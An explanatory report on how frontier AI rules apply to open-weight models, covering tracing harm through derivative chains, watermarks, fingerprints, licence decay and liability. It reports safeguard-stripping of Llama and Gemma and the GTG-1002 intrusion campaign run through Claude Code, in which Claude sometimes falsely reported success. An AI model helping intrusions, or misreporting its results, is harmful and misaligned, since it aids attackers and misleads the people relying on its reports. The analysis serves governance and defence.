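# Open-weight developers and frontier AI regulation: tracing harm and securing participation

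## What are open-weight models, and what do frontier AI rules demand?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without asking permission, given standard software and enough computing power. Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are open-weight models. The developer of a closed model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through an interface the developer runs, like a chat website or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests).

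Most open-weight models are released without their training data or training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. (Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote that framework with Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open weights.) Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild these models from scratch, so "open source", as people often call them, is usually too generous. A few developers release more. Ai2, an American research institute, publishes training data and intermediate checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model saved during training. The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters less for regulation than one might expect, because the weights alone are enough to copy, alter and run a model.

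Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, because other people will already have copies. A developer that keeps its model closed can still open it at any time.

### From the developer to the user

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, has full control over a Qwen model until its release. It chooses the training data, the model's size, the requests the model is trained to refuse, the tests to run, the licence and the release date.

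The developer then uploads the weights to a host such as Hugging Face, an American company whose site held more than two million public models in 2025. The host can remove the upload or require people to identify themselves before downloading it, but it cannot control copies that people have already downloaded.

The downstream modifier then turns the model into a derivative, perhaps by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen data), merging it with another model, or quantising it (storing its numbers less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware). Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026. By August the count had reached 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 added a day, according to the passage that Constellation Research quotes. Many of these are built on other derivatives. Unsloth, a community account that republishes compressed and ready-to-tune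 builds, ranks third as a base for derivatives, behind Qwen and Google. The modifier decides what the altered model will refuse. Alibaba's licence terms may not survive this stage, since Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions are often lost when people re-upload derivatives.

A product builder then puts the derivative inside an application and decides what to filter, what to log and who may sign up. Users of that application control only their requests, while a user who downloads the weights and runs them at home controls all of this, including whether to have a filter.

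So five parties, perhaps in five countries, may have shaped a single output. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that such long supply chains make it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. The middle of the chain is also growing. According to Hugging Face's figures, unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

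### The usual duties, and which of them outlast publication

Frontier AI rules are the laws, codes and company frameworks for general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. Their legal tests and exemptions for open releases differ, but they include much the same duties. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as Tse and colleagues summarise it, requires developers of open models with systemic risk to evaluate them, conduct adversarial testing, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. Frameworks that assume a closed model also require developers to monitor how people use the model and to roll back a bad release.

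| Duty | Can the developer perform it once the weights are public? |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes, if it tests before the upload. Later tests can support a warning but cannot change existing copies. |
| Safeguards | Partly. Trained-in refusals travel with the weights, but others can remove them. Filters work only where the person running the model keeps them on. |
| Security of the weights | No, for the published model. The duty still covers unreleased models. |
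| Monitoring | Only on the developer's own service. |
| Incident reporting | Partly. The developer can report what it learns, but it sees little for itself. |
| Withdrawal | No. It can delete its own upload and stop its own service, and the copies remain. |

The difference between closed and open-weight models is clearest when a developer needs to withdraw one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and asked people to switch.

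The duty to secure model weights is an odd fit for open-weight models. Developers guard weights against theft to keep them from people who would run them without safeguards, but publication makes them available to everyone. The duty still makes sense before publication, and a developer can extend that period by releasing the model in stages. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in 2026, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights last. Until it publishes the weights, a developer can still monitor use, restrict access and withdraw the model.

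Incident reporting requirements still formally apply to developers of open-weight models. In practice, these developers depend on journalists, researchers and victims to tell them about incidents, or on indirect signs such as altered versions of their models appearing on public hosts.

Of the requirements in frontier AI rules, testing is the easiest to apply to open-weight models, though the test has to change. The developer of a closed model can assess the system as it will actually run, with its filters and monitoring in place. Tse and colleagues argue that a test of an open-weight model should instead measure the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of the model after altering it. They conclude that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a closed one.

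The safeguards on some open models can be removed quickly. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, reported tests on open models with their safeguards removed. The newspaper stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to its article, republished by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details. The maker of one removal tool, giving his own figures, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, that these had been downloaded 13 million times, and that he had stripped Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

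The tests show that the refusals can be removed quickly. They are weaker evidence of danger, because an answer may be wrong or may add nothing to what a search engine already offers (the question of marginal risk). Altering and running the largest open models takes serious computing power and skill, which gives some protection, but one capable team can strip out a model's refusals once and republish it for everyone else. Google replied that this is a known problem for all open models and that it evaluates its own rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it holds back models it judges catastrophically risky unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

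A more durable safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for anyone to extract. Tse and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted later tampering far better than models patched after training. But Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering, on gpt-oss, was ineffective, and they doubt how well the method can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Filtering also does not help when a user gives the model the missing information.

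### Who publishes open weights, and how near the frontier they are

The largest developers of open-weight models are now Chinese: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax are also active. In the United States, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon publish open-weight models, as does Mistral in France. Alibaba claims more than three billion downloads in six months. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* (2026) cites Hugging Face figures for 2026 of 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta.

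Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the year to early 2026, the largest share of any country, by Hugging Face's own count. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi*, a Turkish news report on the same data, puts the American share at 36.5%. These shares vary considerably with the method. A Stanford analysis, described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, found only 17.1% for China and 15.8% for the United States between August 2024 and August 2025. The two counts cover different periods and, it seems, different sets of models. Over the site's whole history, about half of all downloads are of models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country, which is a problem for any regulator whose powers stop at a border.

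Most of these downloads are of models far smaller than those at the frontier. Among models of known size, those under one billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion for only 1%, according to a later Hugging Face report summarised in Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). A rule for frontier models would therefore apply to only a tiny part of the open ecosystem, but others build on that part. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

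How far the best open models trail the closed ones depends on the measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published the fullest estimate for cyber capabilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish, where GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

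The estimate is limited to two open models and to cyber. AISI used only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the estimate probably understates their abilities slightly. Most importantly, the comparison shows only that open models had caught up with the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. AISI warns that it does not predict whether open models will match the much larger jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

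AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, which was released in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 but well below the newest closed models. On a simulated attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so it may have few safeguards against cyber misuse for anyone to remove.

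The gap looks smaller on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between an open model's release and the first public closed model with an equal score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December. These figures measure the lag behind public models, and companies may have had equally good private models earlier. The gap may also be starting to widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that tighter chip controls, and closed developers' defences against rivals who train on their models' outputs, could push Chinese developers as far as nine months behind. Even with a lag of a few months, a dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model may be available for download within the year, without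 the closed model's safeguards.

### What openness is good for

Open release has benefits to set against these drawbacks. Outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model itself, and researchers, including those at AISI, can do safety research that requires the weights. Open release also brings competition on price. At advertised rates, one long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hospital or ministry can also run an open model on its own machines, adapt it to local language and law, and keep its data in-house, and no supplier can change or retire the model.

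Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* reports that after American models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company used a Chinese model to investigate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of scientists, acknowledges that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. That seems clearly right for the many small models, and the dispute is about the few most capable ones.

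### Attribution and participation

Attribution means establishing, to the standard a regulator or court needs, which model and whose choices contributed to a harm. With a closed model, the developer's logs may tie an output to an account. But if a fraud ring runs an altered open model on rented servers, the victims see only the messages. To reach the original developer, an investigator has to show that a model wrote the messages and identify its base model, which provenance methods are designed to do. It is harder to show that something the developer did or failed to do made a difference, because a third party removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and the ring chose the victims.

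Developers have less reason to join a regulatory scheme if nobody can trace harm back to them. Testing, paperwork and delay cost money, and developers accept that cost partly because they fear paying more after a disaster. They may still have reason to join when harm can't be traced, because a regulator can check whether a developer tested its model before uploading it, and customers may insist on a tested model. But a developer also has alternatives, such as claiming an exemption or releasing from another country, and it will join willingly only if joining leaves it at least as well off as the best of them.

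## Can harm be traced to the model that helped cause it?

Suppose police are investigating the fraud ring described above, which runs an altered open model on rented servers. To connect a victim's loss to the company that released the original model, they have to establish that an AI model wrote the messages, which derivative the ring used, which base model that derivative came from, and how much the model added to what the ring could have done anyway. Each of these needs its own evidence. The wording of the messages may show that an AI model wrote them. To identify the derivative, investigators usually need a copy of it or the records of whoever hosted it. They may be able to identify the base model from the derivative's weights and documentation. How much the model added depends mostly on facts about the offenders, such as their skills and the other tools they had.

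Investigators can sometimes identify the base model from the messages alone. They could do this if the developer had built a detectable pattern into the model's writing and the pattern survived the ring's changes. They could then name the developer, but the pattern would not show who removed the model's refusals, which may matter a great deal for legal responsibility.

### What a provider's records can settle

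Most of the tracing is easy when a closed provider runs the model itself. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it labelled GTG-1002 and judged, with high confidence, to be backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts, and told the authorities and the affected organisations. It estimated that its model, Claude, had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions.

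Anthropic could report all this because the campaign ran on its own service. It knew that a model was involved and which one, it could group the requests by account, and there was no derivative to identify. Outsiders have had to take much of what it reported on trust because Anthropic did not share the logs.

Even with these records, it is unclear how much difference the model made. The 80 to 90% figure describes how the group divided the work, and a state-backed group could presumably have done that work with more people instead, perhaps more slowly or against fewer targets. Anthropic also reported that the attackers relied mainly on widely available hacking tools, and that Claude sometimes falsely reported success.

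If the group had run an open model on its own machines, only the group would have had the logs. But when a model's weights are open, sometimes other parties have records too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between running a model locally, on a general cloud service, and on a service that specialises in hosting models. A specialised host knows which models its customers use, and could work with developers to monitor that use. A general cloud company may know only who rented the machine. A careful offender will choose the option that leaves the fewest records.

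### Watermarks

Without records, investigators have to work from what the model produced. They can look for a watermark, a statistical pattern in the output that readers do not notice but that a detector can find with a secret key. In one widely used design, the software that generates the text uses the key to divide the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens (words or pieces of words) afresh at each position, and picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would. The detector uses the key to repeat the divisions and counts the green tokens.

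If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each position, a 200-token message by someone else should contain about 50 green tokens. In general, for $T$ tokens of which $G$ are green, with a green share of $\gamma$, the detector computes

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

and flags the text if $z$ is high enough. To wrongly flag only about 1% of other people's messages, it would need to find about 65 green tokens in the 200.

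Closed providers can add such an output watermark as they generate text because they control the software that picks the tokens, but anyone who has the weights can use other software. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) therefore treats output watermarks as unsuitable for open-weight models. The alternative is a weight watermark, where the developer changes the weights so that the model produces the pattern whatever software runs it.

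Developers can train a model to produce watermarked text by distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a watermarked version of itself. GaussMark instead adds a little random noise, generated from a secret key, to some of the weights. Its detector computes which small changes to the original weights would make a given text more likely, and checks whether they line up with the noise. For text unrelated to the key, the score follows a standard normal distribution, so the rate of false alarms is known in advance. MarkTune starts from GaussMark and trains the model further to strengthen the signal, with a penalty for worse writing.

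On unaltered models and text, the best weight watermarks now come close to output watermarks. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* that these weight watermarks do worse once people change the model. All the rates below were measured with 1% false positives allowed.

| Watermark and test model | Detected before alteration | Detected after alteration | Source |
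|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID, an output watermark (Qwen3 4B) | 98.6% | 58% after light paraphrasing of the text, 7% after heavy paraphrasing | Zhao and colleagues |
| MarkTune, a weight watermark (Qwen3 4B) | 96.4% | 85% after light paraphrasing of the text, 25% after heavy paraphrasing | Zhao and colleagues |
| Green-token watermark distilled into the weights (Llama 3.1 8B) | About 98% | 15–25% after fine-tuning, for text on the subject of the fine-tuning; 28–40% for other text | Scharff and colleagues |
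| GaussMark, a weight watermark (Llama 3.1 8B) | About 89% | About 34% after an equal merge with the unwatermarked model | Scharff and colleagues |

The two studies used different models and texts, so their rows should not be read as a ranking. The fine-tuning and merging in the lower rows matter for attribution because ordinary users do both for ordinary reasons. The fine-tuned models in the test were made to specialise in German and mathematics, not to hide anything. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested four common kinds of alteration: fine-tuning, merging, and two ways of shrinking a model. Scharff and colleagues summarise the results as showing that watermarks can survive mild compression but degrade sharply under merging.

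Scharff and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. At each step of training, their method temporarily blends the watermarked model with the original in random proportions and adjusts the weights so that the blend carries the watermark. With one common merging technique, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average, and by up to 51, without making the model noticeably worse. Training took about six hours on eight graphics processors, so cost is hardly an obstacle. But the method is designed to withstand merging, and fine-tuning still weakened the watermark. The models tested had three and eight billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, MarkTune held up better under fine-tuning than two weight watermarks, but those tests used a lightweight form of fine-tuning on similarly small models.

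Even a 1% false positive rate can also produce many false matches when few of the messages screened are watermarked. Suppose investigators screen 10,000 messages, of which 100 came from the watermarked model. A detector that catches 96% of these will flag 96 of them, along with 99 messages from other sources. If fine-tuning has cut detection to 30%, it will flag 30 watermarked messages and the same 99 others. Investigators can do much better if they know that many messages came from one sender, as they often will in a fraud case, because the evidence grows with the amount of text. A network intrusion may leave little text to examine, and short commands probably leave less room for a watermark than prose, since a command often has only one correct form.

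A match can also point to the wrong model. Zhao and colleagues trained an unwatermarked model to imitate a watermarked one, and the copy picked up most of the watermark. This helps a developer find out who has been copying its model, but an investigator trying to find which model wrote a message may instead identify the source of that model's training data. Other researchers have shown that people can forge watermarks. The developer also normally holds the key, so investigators need a company that the investigation might embarrass to run the test or give them the means to run it.

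### Fingerprints and family trees

Unlike a watermark, which identifies a model's output, a fingerprint identifies the model itself. Developers add some fingerprints deliberately, by training the model to give an odd, specific answer to a few secret prompts that they can later put to a suspect model. Other fingerprints occur naturally, because fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. A derivative therefore tends to resemble its parent more than it resembles unrelated models, both in its weights and in how it answers a set of questions. An investigator can compare a suspect model with a list of possible parents and pick the closest. With enough comparisons, the investigator can reconstruct a family tree for a collection of models, which is called lineage recovery.

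All of this requires access to the suspect model. Police who have seized the fraud ring's server can compare weights, and if the ring offers its model as a service, they can at least send it questions. If they have only the messages in victims' inboxes, they can't fingerprint the model. Similar answers are weaker evidence than similar weights, because two unrelated models may have been trained on the same third model's outputs.

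An easier way to recover a lineage is to read what uploaders declare. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, did this for all of Hugging Face. They identified parent models from structured fields, the text of model cards (the description pages that accompany models), and telltale endings in repository names. Judged against GPT-5's reading of a sample of 417 repositories, 94% of the links their method found were right, and it found 94% of the links that existed. It correctly found no parent for only 69% of the models that had none, which would be a serious weakness if the results were used as evidence against a particular company.

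These figures also cover only the links that people disclosed. Someone who alters a model to commit fraud has no reason to upload it, or to name the original model if they do.

Even a complete family tree would not show where the model lost its safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's refusals, so whoever modified the model may not have known they were weakening them. Open weights make this easier to investigate, because anyone can download and test each public ancestor without permission, as long as copies exist. A closed provider may have retired the model by the time the case is heard.

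### What licences and model cards preserve

Developers often attach conditions to their models, such as a ban on using them for surveillance or malware. If everyone who modified a model passed these conditions on with each derivative, the conditions would leave a trail back to the developer and show what each modifier had been told. Xu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how far the conditions are passed on.

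The researchers collected the records of 2,142,823 public model repositories in October 2025 and extracted 1,033,781 parent-child links. Among the models with no parent, 1,916 had licences with ethical restrictions on use. These had 133,812 descendants within ten steps of derivation. The researchers then used a program to search each descendant's licence for restrictions. On a sample of 200 licences, the program was right 96% of the time when it reported a restriction, and it found 91% of the restrictions present.

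Visible evidence of the restrictions halved about every 1.31 steps from the source. Xu and colleagues also examined whether a descendant's public records, together with those of its ancestors, showed which terms applied. One step from the source, the records were sufficient for 38% of models. The share sometimes exceeded half between two and four steps, then fell to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon", the depth at which fewer than a fifth of models remain auditable. Most failures were due to missing licence information.

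Licence terms also weakened in PyPI, the public library of Python software, where packages list their dependencies in a machine-readable form. But they weakened mostly in the first two steps, then roughly levelled off. So the decline among models seems to come from how people record derivatives, which platforms could help change. In simulations, a rule that derivatives inherit their parents' terms had no effect on the horizon when the platform enforced it for fewer than half of the models with missing information, because many families have no stated terms to inherit. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked better, moving the horizon to an average of between eight and nine steps at 50% enforcement and almost twenty at 75%.

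The study covers one platform at one moment. It also measures what the public can see, and a restriction may remain legally binding after it has disappeared from a model's page. Still, other work suggests a similar pattern. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that "responsible AI" licences, which restrict harmful uses, generally require derivatives to keep the restrictions, and it treats a switch to another kind of licence as a break in the chain. Such breaks seem common. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) tracked licences from Hugging Face into applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Licences written specifically for AI survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application, while permissive licences, which ask almost nothing of the user, survived the whole chain 95.1% of the time.

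Model cards might fill some of these gaps. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all (99.6%) had a card, 85% stated a licence, 75.2% had safety-specific fields, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. The safety figure probably overstates how well safety was documented, since many of the safety sections only warned in general terms that the model might produce harmful content and didn't explain how anyone had tested it. Popular models were no better documented than the rest. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, whose models made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it.

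The more important gap for tracing harm is what the cards omit about a model's origins. Many developers train on text that another model wrote, or use another model to judge their own model's answers. Chae and colleagues found that cards rarely disclose this in any standard way. A model can therefore inherit behaviour, including which requests it refuses, from a system that doesn't appear in its family tree. They propose a standard safety card that would list these influences along with the parent models. The card would help investigators when developers and modifiers are honest, but honest ones are the least likely to be under investigation.

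### Whether the model made a difference

Even if the police find the ring's server, match the model on it to a derivative and identify the base, they still have to show that the model made a difference. Fraud rings existed before language models, and without the model this one might have written its messages by hand.

Kapoor and colleagues developed a test that applies here, although they designed it for decisions about releasing models. They define marginal risk as the risk of deliberate misuse that open models add to what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. An analyst who wants to measure it should:

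1. describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. establish how much of this risk exists without open models;
3. establish how well existing defences cope with it;
4. produce evidence of what open models add;
5. consider how easily defenders could adapt;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied this to seven earlier studies of misuse, covering threats such as scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found six incomplete. They said these six studies might still be right, but did not show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

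The test gives different results for different harms. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because altered open models let people without any skill make images of a chosen person. They judged it low for the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. Open models have become much better at hacking since then. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack once in the British and American tests described above, which is reason enough to redo the analysis. The baseline also changes, because each released model adds to what is already available when the next one is released.

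Marginal risk is a causal idea. It compares the world with the release to the world without it, much as a court may ask whether a harm would have happened but for someone's conduct. The difficulty is that the test is about rates, and a victim has a single case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 fraud attempts succeed with the help of an open model, and that 80 would have succeeded without it. If the model never makes an attempt fail that would otherwise have worked, it is responsible for 20 of the 100 successes:

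$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.10 - 0.08}{0.10} = 0.2$$

Here $p_1$ is the success rate with the model and $p_0$ is the rate without it. For each of the 100 victims, there is a one in five chance that the model made the difference, but their inboxes may not show which 20 were harmed because of it. The example also assumes that somebody knows both rates, and nobody does for most kinds of misuse.

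The answer also depends on what the ring would have used instead. A Qwen derivative might have added a lot compared with no language model at all, but nothing compared with a DeepSeek derivative of similar ability. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release made no difference because the others were available, even if open models as a group made the fraud possible. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, which is sensible for someone deciding whether to release a model but less helpful in a dispute, where each side will pick the baseline that suits it.

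Causation is easier to show in some cases. If a seized computer shows that an offender failed for months, then asked a model for help and succeeded the same day, the inference that the model contributed is fairly strong. It is also stronger when the model supplied a skill the offender plainly lacked, as with many of the fake images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so few people would dispute that open models contribute to it. Someone would still have to show which model made a given image. For a capable group like GTG-1002, the model's contribution could be disputed even with full logs.

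### The chain as a whole

To see how the four links combine, suppose investigators have a 0.8 chance of proving that an AI model was used. Given that, they have a 0.5 chance of proving which derivative it was, then a 0.6 chance of proving its base model, and finally a 0.3 chance of proving that the model made a difference. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real cases. The chance of proving the whole chain is

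$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.072$$

or about 7%.

If watermarks, fingerprints and records improved enough for investigators to identify both the derivative and the base model 95% of the time, the total would rise to about 22%. For a closed provider with perfect records, it would be 30%, because the first three links would be certain and the last would be as hard to prove as before. Research on provenance can therefore narrow the gap between open and closed models, but it cannot make harm from either easy to prove.

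A 7% chance of complete proof per incident still leaves a developer exposed. If its model contributed to ten separate incidents, the chance of at least one complete proof would be about 53%, and with fifty it would be about 98%. These figures assume that the incidents are independent, which is optimistic, because if a model has no watermark and its card says nothing useful, the same gaps will hamper every investigation. A developer weighing its exposure would have to consider how often people are likely to misuse its model as well as how hard each case is to prove.

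## Who is legally responsible when someone else misuses an open model?

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a capable model, and a hobbyist removes its refusals and uploads the result. An extortionist uses this derivative to write malware that shuts down a clinic's computers. The staff can't look up a patient's allergies, and they give her a drug that nearly kills her. Suppose also that investigators trace the malware to the derivative and the derivative to its base model, though they often couldn't in practice.

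The patient could sue all three. In an American court, her main claim against the developer would be negligence. She would have to show that the developer owed her a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused her injury.

| Defendant | What the patient has to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist | He attacked the clinic deliberately, and the attack led to her injury. | Finding him and collecting the money |
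| Hobbyist | He was negligent in publishing the altered model, or he knowingly gave the extortionist substantial help. | He may not have known of the attack, and he probably can't pay. |
| Developer | It was negligent in publishing the original, although two other people's choices came between the release and the injury. | Duty, and whether more care would have changed anything |

Only the developer is likely to have enough money to compensate her, and her case against it is the weakest of the three.

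### Negligence in American law

The developer would probably first argue that it owed her no duty. People generally have to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical injury, including injury caused by someone else's misconduct. But judges sometimes rule out a whole category of claims on policy grounds before a jury hears them. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of car dealers. Dealers can foresee that some buyers will drive dangerously, yet courts have held that they need not check whether their customers have valid licences.

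The patient needs something that makes this release unusual, such as test results showing that the model, with its safeguards removed, gave novices hacking skills they could not easily get elsewhere. It isn't enough that a developer whose model gets millions of downloads can be practically certain that someone will remove its safeguards and someone will misuse it, because a large carmaker can be just as certain that some of its customers will kill people.

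Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan thinks courts would and should reject this rule for misuse. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay because its model taught well. Developers also capture only part of the benefit of a general-purpose model, so they would hold back useful releases if they had to pay for all the harm. They would also struggle to insure against such a wide range of possible misuse. He just as firmly rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse. He leaves open how far the duty should extend between these extremes.

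If a court accepts that the developer had a duty, the patient has to identify something the developer did carelessly. Courts generally treat failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. A developer that skipped tests its competitors run would have trouble arguing that it was careful.

She also has to show that proper care would have prevented the injury. If she argues that the refusal training was weak, the developer can answer that the hobbyist would have stripped out stronger training just as easily. A stronger argument is that the developer should have kept hacking material out of the training data or not published the model at all. Even then, the developer can point to other open models that the extortionist could have used.

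The extortionist's crime does not necessarily relieve the developer of liability. Courts once tended to hold that a later crime broke the chain of causation. Under the modern approach, a careless defendant remains liable if the risk of that kind of crime was what made its conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock, for example, can be liable to a tenant whom an intruder attacks. Likewise, if the developer was careless because its model would help people write malware, a malware attack is what it should have guarded against. The developer may still not have to pay the full damages. Some states let a victim collect everything from any one liable defendant, but others make each defendant pay only for its share of the blame, and a jury might assign most of the blame to the extortionist.

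The patient's claim is also stronger because her injury is physical. Negligence law often gives no remedy for purely financial loss, and Ramakrishnan notes that this could complicate a claim by someone whose money a hacker stole from a bank. Victims of a fraud ring would face the same problem even if investigators traced the model perfectly. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

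### Components, licences and the cases so far

The developer might compare itself to a parts supplier. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's Supreme Court refused to hold makers of pumps and valves liable for asbestos in parts that other companies made. The court doubted that manufacturers could insure against the unknowable risks of every product someone might use with theirs.

This protects suppliers whose own parts are sound, so the patient would argue that the model was defective from the start because anyone could remove its refusals in minutes. The developer would answer that all open-weight models share this weakness. Agreeing with the patient might therefore mean treating every capable open model as defective, which gives a court reason to hesitate.

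American product liability law may not cover model weights released for free, because it mainly applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. An abstract of Ramakrishnan's article on The ALI Adviser lists open-source release among the risks that only negligence law is broad enough to address. A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability standards, such as defective design and failure to warn, to AI developers. It would also make deployers liable for harm they cause by misusing a system, according to Mondaq's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies*.

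A licence disclaimer would not protect the developer from the patient's claim, because she never agreed to the licence, though it may bind the hobbyist. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) also notes that a contract can require one party to cover the other's liability, though such a promise from an anonymous hobbyist is worth little. If the licence bans writing malware, the developer can cite the ban as evidence of care, but the patient can cite it as evidence that the developer foresaw the misuse.

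No court appears to have ruled on whether an open-weight developer is liable for what a stranger did with an altered copy of its model. The early suits over foundation models, such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, concern chatbots that companies ran themselves. However, no general immunity would stop a suit against an open-weight developer. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a commentary, points out that no American law shields software as such, and that Section 230 only protects website owners from liability for what their users post.

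In *Garcia*, the plaintiff also sued Google, which had supplied cloud computing to the chatbot company, Character.AI. The court let her pursue claims that Google had supplied a component and had aided and abetted Character.AI, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports. A court may therefore look beyond the company that runs the chatbot, although this ruling decided only that the claims could go ahead, not that Google was liable. Google was also serving a customer it knew, while the developer in the hypothetical has never heard of the extortionist.

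### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, the patient might not need to prove carelessness, because Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products regardless of fault. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so a model released earlier, such as Kimi K3, comes under the older rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By August, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. A patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old law, because a directive does not normally bind private companies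 until a state enacts it.

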